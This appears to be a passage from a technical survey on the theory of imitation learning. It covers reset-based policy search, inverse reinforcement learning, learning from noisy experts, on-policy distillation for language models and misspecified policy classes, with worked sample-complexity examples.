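Suppose a film shows the 20 states in which the expert makes a decision on its way through the binary tree, and a simulator can start the learner in any of them. The learner starts in the last state, where only one decision remains, tries both actions, and keeps the one that earns the reward. It then starts one state earlier, tries both actions there, and finishes the episode with the action it has just learned. It continues this way back to the root. Because each test contains only one unknown decision,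 the learner needs two episodes per state, or 40 in all, compared with an average of about 524,000 for blind search.

The learner in the previous section also needed 40 episodes, but it could only retrace the filmed path. Here the learner keeps whichever action earns more reward, even if the expert took the other one.

### Policy search by dynamic programming

In 2003, Bagnell, Kakade and colleagues, in *Policy search by dynamic programming*, described this procedure for tasks with chance events and any number of states. It needs a starting distribution μ_h for each step h, which should resemble the states that a good policy visits at that step. Beginning with the last step, the learner does the following:

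1. Draw a state from μ_h.
2. Take one of the A actions at random, then follow the policies already learned for the later steps.
3. Record the state, the action and the reward earned from there on. Repeat this n times.
4. Choose the policy for step h that would have earned the most, using importance weighting to correct for the random actions.
5. Fix that policy and move to step h − 1.

The coverage ratio C measures how well the starting distribution suits a policy that the learner wants to match. If d_h(x) is the probability that this policy is in state x at step h, then

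C = max over h and x of d_h(x) / μ_h(x).

If the learner starts from the expert's distribution and the goal is to match the expert, C is 1. If a better courier passes through the east wing on 40 percent of trips but only 10 percent of the starting states are there, C is at least 4, and if none are there, C is infinite. Starting from uniformly random states doesn't solve the tree problem, because only one of the 524,288 states at the last decision is on the right path, which makes C 524,288.

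The proof in Krishnamurthy, Li and Sekhari (2025), in *The Role of Environment Access in Agnostic Reinforcement Learning*, uses the performance difference lemma with the roles of expert and learner exchanged. The performance gap is

Σₕ E[Q(xₕ, expert's action) − Q(xₕ, learner's action)],

where xₕ is now a state on the expert's trip, and Q assumes that the learner's policies finish the episode. The learner's training episodes measure exactly these values. With total reward between 0 and 1 and only one random action per episode, the error at each step is of order √(A log(|Π|H/δ)/n), where Π is the class of policies for one step. Moving from the starting distribution to the expert's multiplies this by at most C, and adding up the steps gives

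gap ≤ H · C · √(A log(|Π|H/δ) / n),

ignoring constants. For a gap of ε, the learner needs H²C²A log(|Π|H/δ)/ε² episodes for each step, and H times as many in total. *Scalable Online Exploration via Coverability* (2024) uses the same dependence on H, A and ε for each step in a version that fits value functions. Doubling the number of actions doubles the total, doubling C multiplies it by 4, and doubling the horizon multiplies it by about 8.

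With 20 steps, three actions, a million policies per step, C = 1 and ε = δ = 0.05, the total is about 190 million episodes. The reward-only method that acts at random throughout needed about 390 trillion. But if the demonstrations included a deterministic expert's actions, behavior cloning would need only about 5,600 demonstrations and no practice. Starting from the expert's states is therefore most useful when the actions are missing or the expert is worth improving on. The bound assumes a new draw from μ_h for every episode, but a small set of demonstrations only approximates the expert's distribution.

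When the starting distribution is exactly the expert's, the policy class only needs to contain the expert's policy. For other distributions, the proof requires a richer class that contains the best response to any policies the learner has already fixed for later steps.

Bagnell and colleagues avoid this requirement by measuring the mismatch between the distributions as a difference instead of a ratio. Their bound adds H times the average total difference in state probabilities. On a 20-step task, an average difference of 0.01 adds 0.2 to the bound, however much the learner practices, but the bound stays finite even when the starting states omit a rare state. In one of their experiments, the starting states came from a simple controller for a simulated walking robot. The policy trained from them had 31 percent lower cost per step than that controller.

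### Good starting states are hard to find without an expert

A suitable starting distribution can exist even if the learner can't find it. Krishnamurthy and colleagues prove this with a version of the rewarded path in which the learner receives images instead of states. After the first step, the learner can't tell whether an image shows a place on the path or off it. There are about 2^H possible images of places on the path and 2^(2H) of places off it. With H = 20, an image picked at random has about a one-in-a-million chance of showing a place on the path.

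Some starting distribution has a coverage ratio of 2 for every policy in the class. Yet any deterministic algorithm that must return a policy from the class needs exponentially many samples in the worst case, even with a simulator that lets it test any action in any image. The policy class is rich enough for the backward method, so the algorithm lacks only images from the right path, which a demonstration supplies for every step.

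### Inverse reinforcement learning without the search

In most imitation problems the learner is not given a reward, so inverse reinforcement learning supplies candidate rewards. Like adversarial imitation, it alternates between updating the reward and training the policy. The standard methods solve a full reinforcement learning problem in every round, beginning at the usual starting state.

*Inverse Reinforcement Learning without Reinforcement Learning* (Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues, 2023) proves that this can take on the order of A^H interactions. Its example is again the tree, with an expert that always goes left and one candidate reward function for each leaf. The standard methods must search for the leaf that the current candidate rewards, although a single demonstration shows the whole path to the expert's leaf. *The Virtues of Pessimism in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024)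 attributes this inefficiency to the learner competing against all policies, when it could match the expert by competing only against policies that visit similar states to the expert's.

Swamy and colleagues remove the search by running the backward procedure from demonstrated states. At each step, the learner takes a random action and finishes the episode with the policies it has already learned. It then chooses the policy whose results are closest to those of the expert's action from the same states, measured by the candidate reward that separates them most. The method uses the expert's actions, but it judges the learner by the results of its own actions rather than by whether they match the expert's.

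For a training error of ε, each step takes at most on the order of

H³A² log(|Π||F|/δ) / ε²

interactions, where F is the class of candidate rewards and an interaction is a single move. The factor A² comes from a proof that considers only the largest possible importance weight, and an analysis using the variance would reduce it to about A. With up to one point per step, the final performance gap is at most εH². To keep the gap at a fixed share α of the maximum reward, ε has to be α/H, so the total over all steps is of order H⁶A²/α², times the logarithm.

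For 20 steps, three actions, a million policies, a million candidate rewards and α = δ = 0.05, the bound is about 7 trillion moves, which is more than the 70 billion needed to try every path on the tree. At 40 steps, the bound rises to about 450 trillion moves, while trying every path would take about 5 × 10²⁰. The theorem's bound is an improvement only on longer tasks, because it grows more slowly with the number of steps.

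The factor H² in the gap is unavoidable for this method, since one early mistake can still lose the reward for the rest of the episode. Behavior cloning has the same worst case, but the backward learner can do better when its practice episodes reveal the errors its later policies make. Swamy and colleagues give an example with three parallel rows, in which the learner earns a point for each step it spends in the top two and the expert stays in the middle. Suppose the learner's policy for step 2 moves down a row in one episode out of ten, and its later policies go straight. On a 100-step task, cloning the expert's first action loses 9.9 points on average. The backward learner instead learns to move up at step 1, so a slip at step 2 only takes it to the middle row, where it still earns points.

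Standard inverse reinforcement learning avoids the H² because it trains on states the learner reaches by itself. Swamy and colleagues' practical method, FILTER, therefore begins some episodes in demonstrated states and others in the task's usual starting states. They could not prove that training on this mixture keeps the errors small on both kinds of episode.

They tested FILTER on three simulated walking tasks and two large mazes, with ten runs per task. The learners had 25 expert demonstrations for each walking task and recordings from an existing public dataset for the mazes. In the walking tasks, the simulator replaced some of the learner's actions with random ones, because cloning would otherwise have matched the expert. On four of the five tasks, FILTER found good policies with far fewer interactions than the same method without resets. Resetting with probability one half worked better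 than always resetting in the walking tasks but worse in the mazes, where exploration is harder. All the maze learners began with a short period of behavior cloning, so those results show what resets add to a cloned policy. The experiments did not vary the horizon, so they don't test the exponential gap.

### A few queries in place of a starting distribution

DELPHI, the algorithm by Amortila and colleagues that combines a few expert queries with a lot of exploration, doesn't need the expert's state distribution because it explores from the usual start. It needs on the order of d log(B/ε) expert queries, plus the d²H⁵AB⁴/ε⁴ exploratory samples mentioned earlier.

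Doubling the horizon multiplies the amount of exploration by 32, and doubling the number of actions doubles it, but neither changes the bound on queries. The factor of A arises because DELPHI tests every action in each state it visits. One factor of H comes from the H states on each trip, and the other four come from the number of trials and trips needed to make the estimates accurate enough.

For d = 10, H = 20, B = 1 and ε = 0.05, DELPHI needs about 30 queries, ignoring constants. Amortila and colleagues estimate that pure imitation needs on the order of dH⁴/ε² queries, which is 640 million for these values. That estimate relies on older bounds. Foster and colleagues' analysis of log loss lowers it considerably when the expert is deterministic and the policy class is suitable.

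Many hard examples for linear value functions hide one correct action among exponentially many, so a single query to the expert solves them. To show that some tasks need more queries, Amortila and colleagues construct one with a hidden string of p bits. Each action flips one bit of the current string, and the learner earns a reward only if it gets close enough to the hidden string. Each expert answer reveals about one bit, so a learner with a polynomial exploration budget needs roughly p answers. Representing the value function linearly takes about p² features, so the lower bound is √d queries, where d is the number of features. If only the expert's policy has to be linear, about p features are enough and the lower bound rises to d.

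### Starting from a cloned policy

Behavior cloning can also shorten the search without resets. If a cloned policy earns a sparse reward with probability p in each episode, the first success takes 1/p episodes on average. On the courier's tree with three corridors per junction, a policy that chooses at random needs 3.5 billion episodes on average. A policy that picks the right corridor with probability 0.6 at each junction needs about 27,000, and one with probability 0.98 needs 1.5.

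More generally, if the clone is right with probability q at every step, p is q^H. With q = 0.9, the expected number of attempts is 8 for 20 steps, 38,000 for 100 steps and 1.4 billion for 200. With a fixed error rate per decision, the number of attempts therefore still grows exponentially, although as 1.11^H instead of 3^H. To keep p from falling as H grows, the error rate has to shrink in proportion to 1/H.

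Log-loss cloning can achieve this, because Foster and colleagues' bound limits the probability of making any mistake during a whole trip. For a million policies and a deterministic expert that always succeeds, about 70 demonstrations guarantee with 95 percent probability that p is at least one half, whatever the horizon. But if every step has its own rule and the number of demonstrations doesn't grow with the task's length, p can fall exponentially as the task gets longer. p can also be tiny when the class doesn't contain the expert's policy.

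*The Coverage Principle* (Chen, Huang and colleagues, 2025) studies the same question for language models, whose pretraining is a form of behavior cloning on human text. It defines a coverage profile, the probability that an answer drawn from the training distribution is at least N times less likely under the model than under that distribution. This probability largely determines how often the model fails when it writes about N answers and keeps the best one.

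The usual measure of pretraining, the average difference in log probability, can be a poor guide to this. If an answer that people give once in a thousand times never appears in the training data, a model may assign it a probability of zero. The average difference is then infinite, but the coverage profile rises by only 0.001. Chen and colleagues show that the average difference can grow linearly with the length of the answer, which would suggest that the number of attempts must grow exponentially. They prove that if the model class contains the training distribution, maximum likelihood training bounds the coverage profile without this dependence on length. In their analysis of a linear model, the coverage achieved by ordinary stochastic gradient descent still depends on length, but normalizing the gradients removes this dependence.

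### When the base model rarely succeeds

Developers often use reinforcement learning to improve a pretrained base model, for example with a reward of 1 for a correct answer. *A Theory of Policy Optimization in Post-Training* (Huang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) measures the base model's coverage by averaging 1/p over prompts, where p is the model's probability of giving a best answer. Averaging p would be misleading because it can hide prompts on which the model almost never succeeds. For example, a model that succeeds half the time on half of the prompts and once in a billion tries on the rest has an average p of 0.25, but needs an average of 500 million attempts per prompt.

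If the average of 1/p is C, sampling C/ε answers to each prompt and keeping the best one fails with probability at most ε. With C = 6 and ε = 0.05, this takes 120 answers. Reinforcement learning can take far longer because it changes the policy that produces the answers. Huang and colleagues construct a case in which C is at most 6 but REINFORCE still needs a number of updates exponential in 1/√ε. Early in training, the policy moves toward answers that are good but not the best. The expected reward rises, but the best answer becomes exponentially rare, so the policy has almost nothing to learn from.

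This happens even with exact gradients, and even if the learner is penalized for moving away from the base model. Huang and colleagues address this by measuring the penalty from the most recent policy and repeatedly updating that reference. For linear policies on fixed features, they prove that the number of samples and updates several such algorithms need depends on the base model's coverage. They call replacing the reference a "reference reset", which does not involve returning an environment to an earlier state.

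Mousavi-Hosseini and Erdogdu (2026), in *Post-Training with Policy Gradients*, study the case where the base model has almost no chance of success. In their setting, a linear model writes an answer of H symbols, each chosen from A options, and only one answer is correct. The number of reward queries needed grows as 1/p, where p is the probability that the base model produces the correct answer. If the model does no better than random guessing, this number is of order A^H. They prove matching lower bounds in the worst case, so no algorithm can do better in general. If the model instead receives a reward after every symbol, showing whether the answer is correct so far, A^H falls to HA. For 20 symbols with 10 options each, that is a reduction from 10²⁰ to 200.

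*Is a Good Foundation Necessary for Efficient Reinforcement Learning?* (2025) proves a related limit on computation. In its hard example, an algorithm can either sample from the base model until it finds the rare good answer, or search through the model's possible parameter values, which takes a number of queries exponential in the number of parameters.

*Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models* (2026) used extra supervised training to make some models more likely to produce a target string and others less likely. In reinforcement learning with a sparse reward, the models that almost never produced the string at first, including the unmodified Qwen3-8B base model, did not learn to produce it.

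### What a reset requires

The methods in this section need different kinds of access to the environment.

| Method | Where episodes begin | Reward | Expert's actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy search by dynamic programming | States from a good starting distribution | Yes | No |
| Swamy and colleagues' backward method | Demonstrated states | No | Yes |
| DELPHI | The usual start, with returns to the state just left | Yes | A few queries |
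| Reinforcement learning from a cloned policy | The usual start | Yes | For cloning |

Resetting is easy for a language model because the state is just the text so far, and the model can continue from any point in a written solution. Many simulators can also load a saved state. In a real hospital, someone could carry the robot to junction 12, but that would not restore the battery level, the open doors or the crowd in the corridor. Swamy and colleagues acknowledge that it isn't clear how to perform their resets in the real world.

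A learner can avoid the need for resets by keeping demonstrated transitions in the data it uses to update its policy. In *The Virtues of Pessimism in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, this method sped up training on four simulated control tasks. The learner reached 90 percent of the expert's performance after 700,000 to 1.5 million steps.

Another option is to reach the starting states by running a policy. *Kinematic State Abstraction and Provably Efficient Rich-Observation Reinforcement Learning* (2019) runs the backward procedure with a policy cover, a set of exploratory policies that together reach the relevant states. A cloned policy can also reach the starting states. For example, the robot starts at the entrance, follows the cloned policy to junction 12 and tries a random corridor there.

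If the clone picks the porter's corridor with probability q in every state, it reaches each of his states at step h at least q^(h−1) times as often as he does. The coverage ratio is therefore at most 1/q^(H−1), and the number of episodes in the bound grows with the square of this ratio. For a 20-step trip, the ratio is at most about 1.5 when q is 0.98, which roughly doubles the number of episodes, and at most about 16,000 when q is 0.6.

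## Experts that make random mistakes

So far, the learner's goal has been to match whatever the porter did on the recorded trips. But a porter who knows the hospital perfectly can still take a wrong turn because someone called his name. If the learner should instead match how he would act without such mistakes, learning from a fixed set of demonstrations can again take exponentially many samples.

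### A clean expert and a noisy record

Sriraman and colleagues model this with a clean policy π*, a noise level η and a noise distribution ν over actions. At each step the expert follows π* with probability 1 − η and otherwise draws an action from ν. The learner therefore sees a noisy expert, whose action probabilities are

π*_η(a | x) = (1 − η) π*(a | x) + η ν(a | x).

The expert carries out the action it draws, so one wrong turn can change every later state in the demonstration. But the performance gap compares the learner with the clean policy, the policy of a porter who is never distracted.

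This differs from the case of an expert whose good policy is itself random. There the learner had to match the randomness, and for a fixed policy class the number of demonstrations grew at most polynomially with the horizon. The recordings can look the same in both cases. Suppose a trip has 200 junctions, any wrong turn ruins the delivery, and the porter errs at 10 percent of junctions. He then delivers about once in 1.4 billion trips. If a robot copies him, mistakes included, its gap is almost zero relative to the porter as he is, but almost 1 relative to the porter without distractions.

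### How mistakes spoil demonstrations

A demonstration is free of noise with probability (1 − η)^H. The probability that it is free of mistakes is at least as high, because a noisy action can be correct by chance.

An example from a proof by Sriraman and colleagues shows why this matters. At every junction but the last, the porter's clean policy is to go left, and noise, when it occurs, always sends him to a locked loading dock. At the last junction, noise picks either of two doors with equal probability. The learner knows everything except which door the clean policy takes, so one clean demonstration would show which of the two candidate policies is correct.

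With η = 0.1, a noisy porter reaches the doors on one trip in 175 if H is 50, and on one trip in 1.3 billion if H is 200. All the other demonstrations end at the loading dock and look the same under both policies. A learner with a million demonstrations of the longer trip will almost certainly have to guess, even though it knows η and ν exactly.

The matching upper bound uses a corrected form of behavior cloning. The learner calculates how each candidate policy would act with the noise added, then picks the candidate whose noisy version makes the demonstrations most probable. The chosen policy's noisy trajectories approach the expert's at the usual rate of log |Π|/n, but the bound loosens much more when the proof moves from noisy trajectories to clean ones. The proof works backward from the last step, and each step loosens the bound by a factor of 1/(1 − η), because only a share 1 − η of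 the noisy trajectories is sure to continue as the clean policy would. Comparing single actions through the noise adds two more such factors.

If the expert and all the candidate policies are deterministic, the number of demonstrations needed is of order

(1 − η)^−(H+2) · log(|Π|/δ) / ε.

Here ε is the permitted squared Hellinger distance between the learner's trajectories and the clean expert's, which for a deterministic expert bounds the performance gap up to a factor of order R. The theorem assumes that the class contains the clean policy and that the learner knows η and ν. (The informal version in the paper's introduction prints log |Π|/ε inside the exponent, but in the formal theorem it is a separate factor.)

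For η = 0.1, the factor (1 − η)^−(H+2) is about 240 when H is 50 and about 1.75 billion when H is 200. It stays small if the expert makes few mistakes over the length of the task. With η = 0.005, it is 2.8 when H is 200.

Sriraman and colleagues also prove a general lower bound for all learners that have only demonstrations, but it holds only for very small ε. In the case closest to deterministic policies, the largest ε the bound allows shrinks exponentially with H. The two-door example doesn't have this restriction, so it is clearer evidence that the exponential sample complexity is real.

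### Asking in the learner's own states

The robot could instead make the trip itself and ask the porter at each junction what he would do. He is still wrong 10 percent of the time, but the robot doesn't have to act on his answers, so a mistake makes one label wrong without affecting the rest of the trip. In the example, the robot reaches the two doors on every trip and asks him which to take. Each answer is right with probability 0.95, and a majority vote over three trips is right with probability 0.99, whether the trip has 50 junctions or 200.

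To turn this into a theorem, Sriraman and colleagues compare how the noisy expert and a noisy version of the learner's policy would answer in the states the learner reaches. If the two sets of answers are close, the learner's trajectories are also close to the clean expert's, and the conversion no longer contains an exponential factor.

Their algorithm, NAIL, keeps a weight for every policy in the class. In each episode it acts according to the weighted mixture of policies, collects the expert's noisy answers, and raises the weights of the policies that best explain them. The number of episodes it needs is of order

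H² log |Π| / (ε²(1 − η)²).

One factor of H in the bound comes from converting noisy distances into clean ones, and the other comes from the cautious weight updates. The bound covers both deterministic experts and experts that choose at random, but for a random expert the performance gap is of order R√ε instead of Rε, so halving the gap can take 16 times as many episodes. Sriraman and colleagues prove a lower bound of order ηH/(ε²(1 − η)²), which accounts for only one of the two factors of H.

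NAIL's interactive bound grows polynomially, but it can still be larger than the bound for demonstrations on short tasks. For a million deterministic policies, η = 0.1 and ε = δ = 0.05, the bound for demonstrations is smaller on trips of fewer than roughly 120 steps, ignoring constants.

### When the horizon drops out

The factor 1/ε² arises because noise can hide rare actions. Suppose one porter never uses a side corridor and another uses it on 1 percent of trips. Without noise, about 300 trips give a 95 percent chance of seeing the second porter use it. If noise also sends each porter there on 5 percent of trips, the learner has to distinguish a rate of 5 percent from 5.9 percent, which takes about 6,900 trips.

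Sriraman and colleagues measure this effect with a number κ. For any action that the expert or a candidate policy sometimes takes, the noise probability is at most κ times the sum of the probabilities those two policies give it. κ is 50 in the side corridor example and 1 if all the policies are deterministic.

If κ is bounded, a learner can avoid any explicit dependence on H. It runs each candidate policy, asks the noisy expert about the states that policy reaches, and discards the candidate if another policy fits the answers much better. However, the number of episodes is then proportional to |Π| instead of log |Π|. It remains open whether a bounded κ is enough to avoid the explicit dependence on H while keeping the number of episodes proportional to log |Π|.

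For deterministic experts there is a better algorithm, and it doesn't need to know the noise. NAILGUN takes the action with the most weight behind it and multiplies a policy's weight by a constant each time the policy matches one of the expert's answers. Whenever the learner departs from the clean expert during a trip, at least half of the weight was on policies that were wrong somewhere on that trip. Their weight relative to the clean policy's then falls by a constant factor on average, as in the halving argument on the tree. The number of episodes needed is of order

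log |Π| / (ε(1 − α(1 + ρ))²),

where α is an upper limit on η, and ρ is an upper limit on the probability that the noise gives to any one action. The learner must know both limits, and α(1 + ρ) must be less than 1. This condition ensures that the right answer is more common than any particular wrong one.

When an expert makes random mistakes and the noise is unknown, it can be impossible to identify the policy the expert means to follow. A porter who always means to go left but errs on 20 percent of trips makes the same choices as one who deliberately varies his route on 20 percent of them.

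The table compares the bounds for a million deterministic policies, with η = α = 0.1, ε = δ = 0.05 and noise that picks each of three corridors equally often. It omits constants.

| Method | What the count measures | H = 50 | H = 200 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cloning a clean expert | Demonstrations | 340 | 340 |
| Corrected cloning of a noisy expert | Demonstrations | 80,000 | 590 billion |
| NAIL | Episodes with queries | 17 million | 270 million |
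| Testing policies one by one | Episodes with queries | 420 million | 420 million |
| NAILGUN | Episodes with queries | 370 | 370 |

### The separation from 2023

Sekhari, Sridharan and colleagues had already proved an exponential separation of this kind in *Selective Sampling and Imitation Learning via Online Regression* (2023). They measure the expert's noise by the margin, the gap in probability between its most likely action and the next most likely one. The learner has to match a policy that always takes the expert's most likely action. In their hard example, the margin is always more than 1/4, yet a learner that sees only noisy demonstrations needs on the order of 2^H of them to come within 1/8 of that policy's reward.

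According to Sekhari and colleagues, the same example defeats AggreVaTe, because a noisy expert's later mistakes can hide the value of a good action.

Their interactive algorithm, RAVIOLI, queries the expert only when its own prediction is too uncertain. If the margin is at least Δ in the states that the target policy visits, and the class of expert models for each step is finite, the total reward lost over all episodes is of order (H/Δ²) times the sum of the logarithms of the class sizes, up to logarithmic factors. For classes as large as those in the hard example, this is at most about H³/Δ². The margin may be small in other states. For example, a human driver may be unsure what to do in an emergency that a good driver never gets into.

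Sriraman and colleagues say the earlier result covers only specific policy classes and requires strong assumptions about the environment. Their own upper bounds apply to any finite policy class that contains the clean policy.

### On-policy distillation

Language models are the main application that Sriraman and colleagues have in mind. For these models, behavior cloning from a teacher model's answers is called supervised fine-tuning. The interactive alternative is on-policy distillation, which Viano and colleagues class as a counterpart of DAgger. The feedback is usually the teacher's probabilities for the next token (a word or part of a word) at each point in the student's text.

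The usual training loss is the reverse KL divergence, the average over the student's own answers of

Σₜ log [ π_student(yₜ | text so far) / π_teacher(yₜ | text so far) ],

where yₜ is the token the student wrote at position t. The loss penalizes the student for writing tokens that the teacher considers unlikely. A forward version instead draws a token from the teacher at each point and trains the student to predict it.

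On-policy distillation often outperforms supervised fine-tuning in practice, which is puzzling because log-loss cloning of a clean expert is already horizon-free, and interaction can't improve its worst case in general. Noise in the expert is one possible explanation. It also led Sriraman and colleagues to suggest that the student generate text during training the same way it will in use, for example by always choosing its most likely token. Standard on-policy distillation samples tokens from the student's probabilities, so unlucky draws can produce text on which the teacher's guidance is of little use.

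### Adding numbers with a distracted teacher

In the first experiment, a small transformer had to add 31 numbers modulo 7, writing down the running total after each one. For the numbers 3, 5 and 6, the totals are 3, 1 and 0. The clean teacher was almost always right. The noisy teacher replaced each total with a random digit with probability 0.2, and once a replacement made a total wrong, all later digits were random. Only about 0.3 percent of its demonstrations had no mistakes.

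Cloning learned fastest from a clean teacher. With the noisy teacher, cloning and both versions of standard on-policy distillation failed to learn the task even after 3 million examples, while the forward and reverse versions of NAIL reached perfect accuracy. These NAIL versions use ordinary gradient descent instead of keeping a weight for every policy.

The setup favors NAIL's way of writing text. Even when η was 0, the teacher's answers became random after any mistake in the student's text, and the forward version of standard distillation still stayed near chance. The cloning baseline predicted the noisy digits directly, without the correction for known noise that the theorem uses. In further tests with 3 to 31 numbers and noise levels from 0 to 0.2, NAIL remained stable. Cloning failed on long sequences with high noise, but a little noise helped it in some intermediate cases, possibly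 by exposing it to unusual states.

The second experiment used GSM-8K, a set of grade-school math problems. The teacher was Gemma3-1B-IT and the student was the smaller Gemma3-270M-IT, which solved 9.09 percent of the problems before training. Raising the teacher's sampling temperature added noise by making its choice of tokens more random. The teacher solved 59.89 percent of the problems at temperature 1. At temperature 4, a token that was 10,000 times as likely as another at temperature 1 became only 10 times as likely, and the teacher solved none.

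With the temperature-1 teacher, all the interactive methods did much better than cloning, and the forward versions reached about 40 percent. With the temperature-4 teacher, cloning made the student worse, and standard distillation reduced its accuracy to zero. The reverse version of NAIL still improved on the untrained student. The paper is inconsistent about the forward version, which is listed among the failures in the main text but also passed the 9.09 percent baseline in the appendix. The student was also much smaller than the teacher, so noise may not explain all the differences.

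### How realistic the noise is

A language model that samples its text makes a fresh random draw at every token, but the chance of a harmful draw varies. Many tokens can be replaced without consequences, while a wrong digit may ruin the solution. Sriraman and colleagues leave noise that targets such pivotal tokens to future work.

People's mistakes are less likely to be independent. If a porter errs at 10 percent of junctions because he is ill one day in ten and gets everything wrong that day, 90 percent of his trips are flawless however long they are, so the factor (1 − η)^−H does not arise. But interaction cannot correct a porter's fixed misconception about one junction, because it removes only errors that vary from one answer to the next, and he will repeat this one every time the robot asks.

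Exponentially many demonstrations are needed only if the mistakes also prevent the expert from reaching later states. If every corridor in the example led on to the next junction, each recording would show a choice of door, and three demonstrations would be as useful as three questions.

The expert's success rate roughly indicates how many extra demonstrations its random mistakes make necessary. If any mistake ruins the result and the clean policy always succeeds, the noisy expert succeeds with probability (1 − η)^H, and the number of demonstrations needed grows by a factor of roughly one divided by that probability. For a teacher that solves 60 percent of problems, the factor is less than 2. It can be larger if mistakes lead to a mediocre alternative that still earns some reward. Otherwise, it is enormous only for a teacher that gives good advice at each step but almost never completes the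 task, like the temperature-4 model.

A second group found no advantage for interaction when the teachers were more ordinary models trained by reinforcement learning. In *When Does Online Imitation Learning Help in LLM Post-Training?*, Zhang, Gai and colleagues (2026) trained students that started from the same base models as their teachers. On arithmetic puzzles and two sets of math problems, supervised fine-tuning matched the teacher, and on-policy distillation was neither more accurate nor faster. The experiment does not test the noise theorem, because the students only had to match the teacher as it was, not a version without noise. But it suggests that a well-trained teacher's randomness is not enough to explain the advantage of on-policy distillation. Zhang and colleagues attribute that advantage to the student's inability to represent the teacher's policy.

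## Learners that cannot represent the expert's policy

A small language model that learns from a large one usually can't reproduce the large model's probabilities for every text, however much data it has. *Efficient Imitation Under Misspecification* (Espinosa-Dice, Choudhury and colleagues, 2025) gives similar examples from robotics, such as a humanoid whose body differs from that of the person it copies, and a robot whose limbs have changed slightly through wear. Theorists call this misspecification, meaning that the policy class Π does not contain the expert's policy. The horizon-free guarantee for log loss then no longer applies, and the learner has to choose among policies that all differ from the expert's.

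### A close fit that gives wrong answers

Suppose a teacher model gives one fixed, correct answer of 100 tokens to each prompt, and one wrong token makes the answer incorrect. For 1 prompt in 100, the answer is in Finnish. The policy class contains two students, a specialist and a generalist. The specialist copies the teacher perfectly except in Finnish, where it gives each of the teacher's tokens a probability of 0.01. The generalist gives each of the teacher's tokens a probability of 0.96 on every prompt.

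The specialist's average log loss is 0.01 × 100 × ln 100, or about 4.6 per answer. The generalist's is 100 × ln(1/0.96), or about 4.1, so minimizing log loss selects the generalist. But the generalist completes only 1.7 percent of answers without a mistake, while the specialist is right on 99 percent of prompts.

More data makes the outcome worse. With 20 demonstrations, there is an 82 percent chance that none is in Finnish, in which case the learner picks the specialist. With a million, it almost certainly picks the generalist. The generalist has the lower log loss at any answer length, because both policies' losses grow in proportion to length, but choosing it does less harm when answers are short. With 10 tokens, it would still be right 66 percent of the time.

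### What enough data permits

*Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs at the Next-Token Prediction Barrier* measures such failures with an approximation factor C. Given enough data, the squared Hellinger distance between the learner's trajectories and the expert's is at most C times the smallest that any policy in the class achieves. In the example with 100 tokens, the squared distance is 0.02 for the specialist and 1.74 for the generalist, so choosing the generalist gives a factor of 87. With 10 tokens, the factor is 18.

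For log loss, Rohatgi and colleagues prove that C is at most of order H log(W)/δ. W limits how many times more likely the teacher can be than a student to take any single action, and δ is the allowed probability of failure. Without the limit W, C can be infinite. The factor of H remains even with unlimited data.

The data contain enough information to avoid it. A method from statistics called the ρ-estimator achieves a constant C, whatever the horizon. For each demonstration, it takes the probabilities p and q that two candidate policies give to the expert's actions over the whole trajectory, and computes

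(√q − √p) / (√q + √p).

A higher score is worse for the candidate with probability p, and the score always lies between −1 and 1. The method compares each candidate with every rival and chooses the one whose highest average score is lowest. In the example, the specialist scores −0.77 against the generalist on ordinary prompts and +1 on Finnish ones, for an average of −0.75. The Finnish prompts can add at most 0.01 to that average, whereas under log loss they outweighed all the other prompts.

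If the expert may choose actions at random, the bound on the performance gap grows with the square root of C. For example, if the best policy in the class is 0.01 away from the expert's policy and the reward range is 1, increasing C from 1 to 100 raises the part of the bound that depends on C from 0.01 to 0.1, ignoring constants.

### What efficient algorithms can achieve

The ρ-estimator compares every candidate with every other one, which is impractical for a neural network with millions of parameters but takes little computation for a short list of candidates. Rohatgi and colleagues therefore train several policies with log loss on separate parts of the data and use the ρ-estimator to choose among them. This removes the factor 1/δ from C. If the teacher also reveals its probabilities, the learner can mix a small share of them into its own inside the logarithm, which replaces log W with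 a term logarithmic in H and the amount of data.

Neither change removes the factor of H, and no method that adds up separate losses for each token can avoid it in general. The proof covers any learner that fixes its rule for each step before considering the teacher's later steps, even if it knows the teacher's policy for the steps so far, so it applies to some interactive methods too. However, in the proof's example the best policy's squared distance is only 2^(−H). With H = 20, multiplying that distance by 20 gives about 0.00002, so the example doesn't show that the factor of H reduces reward by much.

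Rohatgi and colleagues also study whether a different polynomial-time algorithm could do better. They use models that compute each token's probability from a linear combination of known features. If such a model can represent the teacher, minimizing log loss learns it in polynomial time. If it can't, no polynomial-time algorithm can achieve an approximation factor that stays below e^((log H)^(1−c)) for any fixed c > 0, a bound that grows more slowly than any power of H. The proof relies on a standard assumption in cryptography, that it is hard to find a hidden set of bits from noisy reports of whether their sum is odd or even. The result doesn't rule out a factor such as √H, and it doesn't apply to learners that see the teacher's probabilities.

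For a vocabulary of two tokens, a slower algorithm can reduce the factor to about H/K by learning K tokens at a time. With H = 1,000 and K = 10, the factor falls from 1,000 to about 100. The running time is polynomial for any fixed K but increases steeply with K.

### Choosing which mistakes to make

A learner that must make some mistakes should make the least harmful ones, but demonstrations don't show which those are. In the earlier example with the lobby, ward and basement, suppose the robot's camera can't read the lobby sign on one trip in ten, and on those trips the robot turns right, into the basement. A learner that could represent the porter's policy would stop doing this after enough demonstrations. This robot will keep making the wrong turn, but it can still cut its average loss from 10 points to 0.1 by learning the porter's rule for the basement.

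Espinosa-Dice and colleagues first prove that a limited number of demonstrations is enough to learn well in this setting if the class is finite and the learner knows the transitions. Their algorithm, STILE, picks the policy whose distribution over states and actions looks most like the expert's under the test that best separates the two. With H in place of the paper's measure of task length, the performance gap is of order

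3H · (smallest distance between a policy's distribution and the expert's) + H√(log(|Π|/δ)/N),

up to logarithmic factors in the second term, where N is the number of expert samples. On a 20-step task with a smallest distance of 0.01, the first term is 0.6 points out of 20, and more data doesn't reduce it.

STILE is not meant to be computationally efficient. For a practical method, Espinosa-Dice and colleagues use inverse reinforcement learning that restarts episodes from demonstrated states, as in the work of Swamy and colleagues. Their guarantee requires approximate policy completeness. In reinforcement learning, this condition means that the policy class can improve on any of its own policies nearly as much as a learner free to choose the best action separately in every state. They extend it to imitation, where the reward is unknown, and apply it to the expert's states. The condition can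 hold for a robot too wide for the porter's passage if another corridor is almost as good. They prove that when the condition holds, the method avoids errors that grow with the square of the horizon.

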